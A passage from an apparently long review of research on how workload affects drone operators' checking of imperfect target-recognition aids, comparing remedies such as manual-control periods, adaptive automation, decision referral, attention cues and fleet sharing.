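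Misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts but affected behaviour differently. People complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and agreed more often that no target was present when it was prone to false alarms. Meyer's distinction therefore doesn't depend on one error being easier to notice. The similar loss of trust suggests that false alarms may have done more harm in some earlier experiments partly because they were so obvious.

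Yamani also reports that trust helped explain how errors affected operators' compliance with alerts, but not how errors affected their reliance on the aid's silence. This fits the evidence from the tracking experiments that people can look at an aid less without trusting it more. An operator who says they distrust the aid may respond slowly to its alerts and still fail to look when it is silent.

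*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) reports an experiment in which people monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Adding a drone with a poor aid could therefore change how people treat the aids they already have. If the poor aid mostly raises false alarms, people might ignore correct alerts from the others. Jackson did not compare two drones with one, so the experiment doesn't show how fleet size itself affects trust.

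### Which errors get past a busy operator?

A target can go undetected because the aid missed it and the operator didn't look, or because the operator failed to act on a correct alert. Let *m* be the share of targets that the aid misses, *s* the chance that the operator finds a target without an alert, and *a* the chance that they act on a correct alert. Then

share of targets undetected = *m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

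The first term counts undetected aid failures. The second counts correct alerts that the operator ignored or reached too late.

The next table uses made-up values. The miss-prone aid misses 30% of targets and the false-alarm-prone aid misses 5%. When the load rises, the operator's chance of finding a target without an alert falls from 90% to 30%. The operator's chance of acting on a correct alert stays at 95% with the miss-prone aid but falls from 95% to 60% with the false-alarm-prone aid, because a busy operator puts off checking alerts that are often false.

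| Undetected per 100 targets | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Miss-prone aid: no alert, operator didn't find the target | 3 | 21 |
| Miss-prone aid: correct alert not acted on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| False-alarm-prone aid: no alert, operator didn't find the target | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| False-alarm-prone aid: correct alert not acted on | 4.75 | 38 |

In this example, the busy operator overlooks more targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, but most undetected aid failures come from the miss-prone one. The Illinois results could reflect something similar. Busy pilots detected fewer faults with the false-alarm-prone aid, even though it had signaled nearly all of them.

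Higher load is therefore most likely to make operators overlook an aid's failures when they are misses. To find a miss, an operator has to look without being prompted, and the gauge experiments of 1993 showed how badly people can do this when they have other tasks. The Army experiment gives only limited support, because load reduced detection with both kinds of cue.

There is less evidence that busy people accept more false alarms. In the 2022 tracking experiment by Sato and colleagues, people handled false alarms about as accurately when tracking was harder. People who searched four drone videos for open tailgates also rejected nearly all the ordinary vehicles that the aid had marked. But false alarms were fairly easy to recognise in both tasks, and the students with the hard-to-read gauge accepted 35% of theirs. Identifying a blurred tank that expires after 20 seconds may be more like reading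 that gauge than spotting an open tailgate.

Many target aids also give a recommendation for every image, so they are never silent in Meyer's sense. For such aids, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish wrong advice from missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Lin's tank aid gave wrong advice on 20 of every 100 images, and by the estimates above, students followed about 9 of those 20 errors under both light and heavy load.

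The kind of error also matters when a busy operator never opens an image. Under management by exception, a false alarm on that image leads to a mistaken strike, whereas a miss only leaves a real target unstruck.

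## Does relieving the load restore checking?

If extra work stops operators from checking an aid's outputs, they should check again when the load falls. If their checking stays poor, something else, such as habit, must be the cause. The students who kept following an aid after the time pressure ended hint at such a habit, although it did them no harm.

Reducing an operator's load usually means automating part of the job, and the new automation can also fail. The operator may feel less busy and know more about the mission but still check no more of the aid's outputs than before. Researchers can tell whether checking has recovered only by counting the aid failures that operators catch, and few have done so.

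### Ten minutes of manual control

The remedy with the clearest effect on monitoring temporarily gave people more to do. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran three half-hour sessions using the three tasks from the 1993 gauge experiments, with software again monitoring the engine. In the middle of the second session, they made everyone in one group monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes, then switched the software back on. In another group, they did this only with people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

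All the groups caught few of the software's failures in their first 40 minutes of using it. Two of the groups then had ten minutes of manual control, and both caught significantly more failures afterward.

People monitored better after the manual period even though the tracking and fuel tasks were the same as before, so those tasks can't have been using up all the attention that monitoring needed. The alternating group in the 1993 experiment supports the same conclusion. Load still seems to matter, because people with only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. But it may matter mostly by giving people a reason to neglect the gauges, and a period of manual work can apparently reduce that neglect.

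The experiment doesn't show why people improved. Manual monitoring may have reminded them what a fault looks like or how often faults occur, or it may have led them to think the gauges were important. People selected for poor scores also tend to do better next time anyway, which could account for some of the improvement in the second group, but not in the first, where everyone received the manual period.

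The equivalent for a drone operator would be to classify images unaided from time to time, with the target aid switched off. This would be practical only in a quiet period or with a small fleet, because the operator with eight vehicles in the time budget above had time to examine less than a third of the images.

### Short breaks from tracking

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tried to help participants by reducing their other work. Participants did the same three tasks, but software took over the tracking for short periods, averaging ten seconds in the first experiment. The researchers analyzed data from 36 of the 40 students in each of the two experiments.

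In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp controlled the timing. A program calculated an engagement index from the power of three bands of brain waves,

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

and used it to switch the tracking between manual and automatic. In the second experiment, participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of relief. Both experiments paired these people with control participants, who got the same breaks at the same moments but had no influence over them.

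| | Automation failures caught | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brain waves set the timing | 87% | 59 |
| Their control partners | 77% | 63 |
| Participant pressed a button | 89% | 73 |
| Their control partners | 82% | 61 |

People caught somewhat more failures when their brain waves triggered the breaks or when they chose the breaks themselves by pressing a button, but neither difference was statistically significant. Having the button significantly raised workload and made people worse at managing fuel. Bailey and colleagues suggest that deciding when to ask for help was an extra task. People who pressed the button more often also reported more workload and tracked less accurately, but they may have pressed it more because they were already struggling.

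These experiments tested only the timing of relief, because the control partners had the same amount of it. All four groups caught far more than the 33% of failures that people caught in 1993 when the software's reliability was constant. That would fit the idea that breaks from tracking help, but the software's reliability and the length of the sessions also differed. In the Navy report's more direct comparison, automating the tracking helped people monitor the gauges, but the benefit faded with practice.

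### A target aid that came on when awareness fell

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used a task closer to drone work. Sixteen young adults each supervised one drone and one ground robot in five-minute missions. The drone reported 20 possible targets per mission, and participants had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it as enemy or unknown. The robot stopped seven times, at a place of interest or an obstacle, and waited for the participant to look at its camera picture and tell the robot to continue or reroute it. Participants also listened for their call sign on the radio and answered yes-or-no questions about the mission.

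The last task measured awareness. Eight times in each mission, the icon of a target the participant had already identified jumped to a new place on the map, and they had to press the space bar when they noticed the move.

Everyone worked without an aid for the first half of each mission. In some missions, they continued that way. In others, a target aid took over identifying targets at the halfway point. In the adaptive condition, the aid came on then only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the first four map changes.

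| | No aid | Aid always came on | Aid came on if awareness was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one between the two aided conditions in questions answered. People with the aid also answered more of their radio calls. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so people without the aid probably left many of them unanswered. The scores for those questions may therefore partly reflect how much time people had to respond, as well as how well they understood the situation.

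Parasuraman and colleagues credit the adaptive aid's advantage to its sensitivity to each person's needs. But participants noticed so few changes that the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, four per participant. In those 60, they got the same aid at the same moment as in the condition where it always came on. Leaving out the people whose aid had stayed off didn't change the statistical results. It is hard to see how the adaptive rule could have caused a difference of 15 percentage points when it almost never changed what happened.

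The gain from having an aid at all is more convincing. It fits a preliminary experiment in which reducing the work improved the awareness of 16 other people who had no aid. They noticed 42% of the map changes that occurred while they were working on the drone's targets when the drone reported ten targets, compared with 28% when it reported 20. They noticed only about 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing alert from the robot, whatever the number of targets.

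None of this shows that people checked the target aid, because the experiment measured awareness and workload, not reliance. Parasuraman and colleagues don't say how often the aid was wrong, and they didn't analyse target identification after the aid took over. Participants were told to monitor its results, but someone who stopped looking at the target images would have had more time for the map and the radio, and could have produced the same improvements.

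### Choosing which cases a person judges

Another approach is to accept that operators can't check everything and refer to them only the cases where a person would help most. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out how to do this when people make more mistakes as they receive more cases.

Their algorithm handles a batch of objects, each either hostile or harmless. It needs the aid's estimate *p* of the probability that each object is hostile, the cost *A* of a false alarm and the cost *B* of a miss. It also needs two error rates for the operator, measured beforehand at each task load *w*, where *w* is the number of cases sent. One is *f*(*w*), the share of harmless objects that the operator calls hostile, and the other is *m*(*w*), the share of hostile objects that the operator misses.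 If correct decisions cost nothing,

cost if the aid decides = the smaller of (1 − *p*)*A* and *pB*

cost if the operator decides = (1 − *p*)*f*(*w*)*A* + *pm*(*w*)*B*.

The first cost minus the second is the referral index, the expected saving from sending that object to the operator. (The full version also subtracts a fixed cost for each referral, which was zero in the experiment with people.) The algorithm then takes these steps:

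1. For one possible task load, calculate the index of every object.
2. Pick the objects with the highest indices, up to that load, and add up their savings.
3. Repeat for every other load the operator could be given.
4. Send the set of objects with the largest total saving, and let the aid decide the rest.

The next table uses the penalties from the experiment, 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, with made-up error rates for the operator. With seven cases, the operator raises false alarms on 10% of harmless objects and misses 15% of hostile ones. With 15 cases, the rates are 25% and 30%.

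| Aid's estimate that the object is hostile | Cost if the aid decides | Cost if the operator decides, 7 cases | Cost if the operator decides, 15 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 1.20 | 2.64 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.70 | 3.44 |

The aid should handle the objects at 5% and 90% itself, because it is confident about them and the operator would do worse. If a batch also has seven objects at 40% and eight at 20%, sending the operator only the seven at 40% saves 7 × 3.60, or about 25. Each of the other eight also looks worth sending, but sending all 15 saves only about 16, because the heavier load makes the operator worse at judging the first seven.

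Kaza and colleagues measured the operator's error rates by having people classify objects on a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Participants followed a written decision rule that, if applied without mistakes, would catch 87% of hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6% of harmless ones. When time ran out, the program labelled the remaining objects at random.

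A simple model came within ten percentage points of the results. It assumes that people spend 12 seconds on each object, finish ten, and leave the rest to chance. With 15 objects, it predicts that they would catch about 75% of the hostile ones and raise false alarms on about 20% of the harmless ones. In this task, load seems to have caused errors mainly because people ran out of time, as in the time budget above, rather than because they judged each object less well.

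The estimates may overstate how well busy operators perform. The researchers discarded data from ten of the 28 participants because they had completed less than 55% of the objects. Some of them may not have been trying, but others may have coped worst with the load.

In a second experiment, 14 people classified objects chosen from 12 batches of 30. The algorithm selected the objects in half of the rounds. In the other half, people received seven objects at random, the best fixed number for a policy that ignores the aid's observations. Overall, the penalties for mistakes were significantly lower with the algorithm. In computer simulations, they were at least 15% lower than with the random policy.

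In the simulations, a version of the algorithm that always sent the same number of cases, but still chose the most useful ones, did almost as well as the full version. This suggests that most of the gain came from choosing the right cases, and that adjusting the load from batch to batch added little in those conditions. Random selection is a weak baseline, and Kaza and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with operators who saw the aid's answers and chose for themselves what to check.

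People judged the referred objects without seeing the aid's answer, so they couldn't just accept it. But they received only 70 to 100 of the 360 objects, and the aid decided the rest alone. No one saw those decisions before they took effect, as with the recommendations on unopened images under management by exception. The algorithm did limit the harm by leaving the aid the objects that would gain least from a second opinion, but that protection depends on the aid's probabilities being accurate. If the aid is confident that a new kind of friendly vehicle is hostile, the algorithm won't refer the vehicle to a person, who might have caught the mistake.

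### Directing attention instead of freeing it

Variable-priority training is meant to change how operators divide their attention without changing their workload. Trainees practise several tasks at once, and the instructor changes which task matters most from one block of practice to the next, so that they learn how their performance on each task changes with the attention they give it. The longer practice in the gauge experiments by Singh and colleagues did not include these shifts in priority, and it did little to reduce complacency.

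In the 2022 tracking experiment by Sato and colleagues, people who had to prioritize tracking looked at the gauges less than people who could let their tracking get worse, so priorities can change how much people check even when the tasks stay the same. This is indirect evidence that training could help, but Sato and colleagues set the priorities for a single experiment, which doesn't show that training would have a lasting effect. The Illinois experiment with a false-alarm-prone target aid also showed that more attention isn't always better.

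Software can also direct the operator's attention during the mission. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training programmes. Each acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy, while three simulated operators flew drones ahead of it to look for missiles. An eye tracker recorded where the commander looked. If an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander didn't look at it within three seconds, the software showed a message or a blinking box.

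Commanders scored higher with these cues than without them, but the difference appeared only among people who had the cues in their second mission. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help people who already know the task. Practice could also explain the pattern. If the cues and one mission of practice raise the score by similar amounts, the gains add up for people who get the cues second and cancel out for people who get them first. The effect of the cues would then be about half the difference seen among people who had them second.

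The cues did not change how soon commanders made their first decision after an interruption. Participants praised the system in interviews, but 88% hadn't noticed the cues, so their opinions are weak evidence about the cues.

The experiment didn't measure whether commanders caught an aid's errors, and this kind of cue is poorly suited to helping them do so. The software could point to a lost drone because it had detected the loss, but when a target aid mislabels a tank, no software has detected an error. An eye tracker could still warn operators that they were about to approve an image they hadn't looked at. That would prevent the most careless approvals, but not approvals by operators who look at the image and miss the error.

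Explanations are meant to make errors easier to notice by showing why the software acted. An early study of this idea, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), showed people 90-second recordings of missions with four small drones. The drones announced what they had detected and how they were responding, for example by flying lower and slower in mist. Some of the announcements were wrong. Seventy-eight online workers watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

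When one drone reported an event, just over 80% of the online workers looked at its video to check, or said they had wanted to. When two drones reported events at about the same time, only about 20% looked at both videos. The screen always showed four drones, so the drop came from having more to check at once, not from a larger fleet. These figures come from the workers' written answers, not from eye tracking.

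Longer explanations didn't help. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both with brief explanations, and 48% did with detailed ones. With so few viewers per recording, that difference amounts to only a few people. But the detail took time to read, and explanations can take the place of checking, since some viewers looked at the still pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video.

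Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted a drone's detection of a person when nobody was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the software. Their study can't establish that, because every recording included some explanation. It does show that even experienced people can accept a false detection despite being given an explanation.

### Sharing the fleet between operators

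Adding a second operator leaves each person with fewer vehicles without automating more of the work, so there should be more time to check each image. But the operators then have to agree on who is watching what and hand over aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, describe teams in which several pilots together manage a larger number of aircraft, and point out that each pilot has to switch attention between aircraft and tasks.

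*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) treats coordination as an added demand that makes work with several aircraft more complex. In its desktop simulation, the number of aircraft sets the task load, so the study doesn't separate the effect of more vehicles from the effect of more work.

The time budget can show how much coordination time would cancel the benefit of splitting the fleet between two operators. The imaginary operator has eight vehicles, each sending one output a minute. If two such operators split that fleet, each spends some time coordinating with the other, but all the other values stay the same.

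| | Time each spends coordinating | Outputs checked | Errors let through per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, eight vehicles | None | 30% | 0.58 |
| Two operators, four vehicles each | None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Two operators, four vehicles each | 15% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Two operators, four vehicles each | 30% | 45% | 0.48 |
| Two operators, four vehicles each | 40% | 30% | 0.58 |

If coordination takes 15% of each person's time, it cancels more than a third of the improvement. At 40%, the pair check no more than one person did alone. Giving each operator a fixed part of the fleet would keep coordination low, but one could be overwhelmed while the other had little to do. A shared pool of aircraft evens out the work but requires more handovers.

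### Which remedies helped people catch failures?

The table ranks the remedies first by the strength of the evidence that they help operators detect aid failures, then by their effect on workload. The bottom two have only indirect support.

| Remedy | Aid failures caught | Workload | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of manual control | Significantly more | More manual work for ten minutes | None reported |
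| Sending selected cases to a person | Not counted separately | Set by the algorithm | Less costly mistakes overall |
| Well-timed breaks from tracking | Slightly more, not significant | No clear change with brain waves; higher with a button | Worse fuel management with a button |
| Target aid that takes over halfway | Not measured | Lower | Better awareness of the map |
| Eye-tracking cues | Not measured | Not measured | Higher mission score, favourable opinions |
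| Explanations | Most experienced viewers accepted a false detection | Higher with two events than with one | Brief ones understood better than detailed ones |
| Variable-priority training | Indirect evidence only | Tasks stay the same | Priorities affect where people look |
| Sharing the fleet | Calculation only | Depends on coordination | Requires a second operator |

The evidence that load reduces checking is weaker here than in the experiments that added work. The only remedy that clearly helped people catch more failures temporarily gave them more to do, and the one that clearly lowered workload was reported without a count of failures. People notice more of what is happening when they have fewer targets to identify. Whether they use the extra time to check the aid probably depends on what else they have to do and whether they have recently had a reason to doubt the aid.
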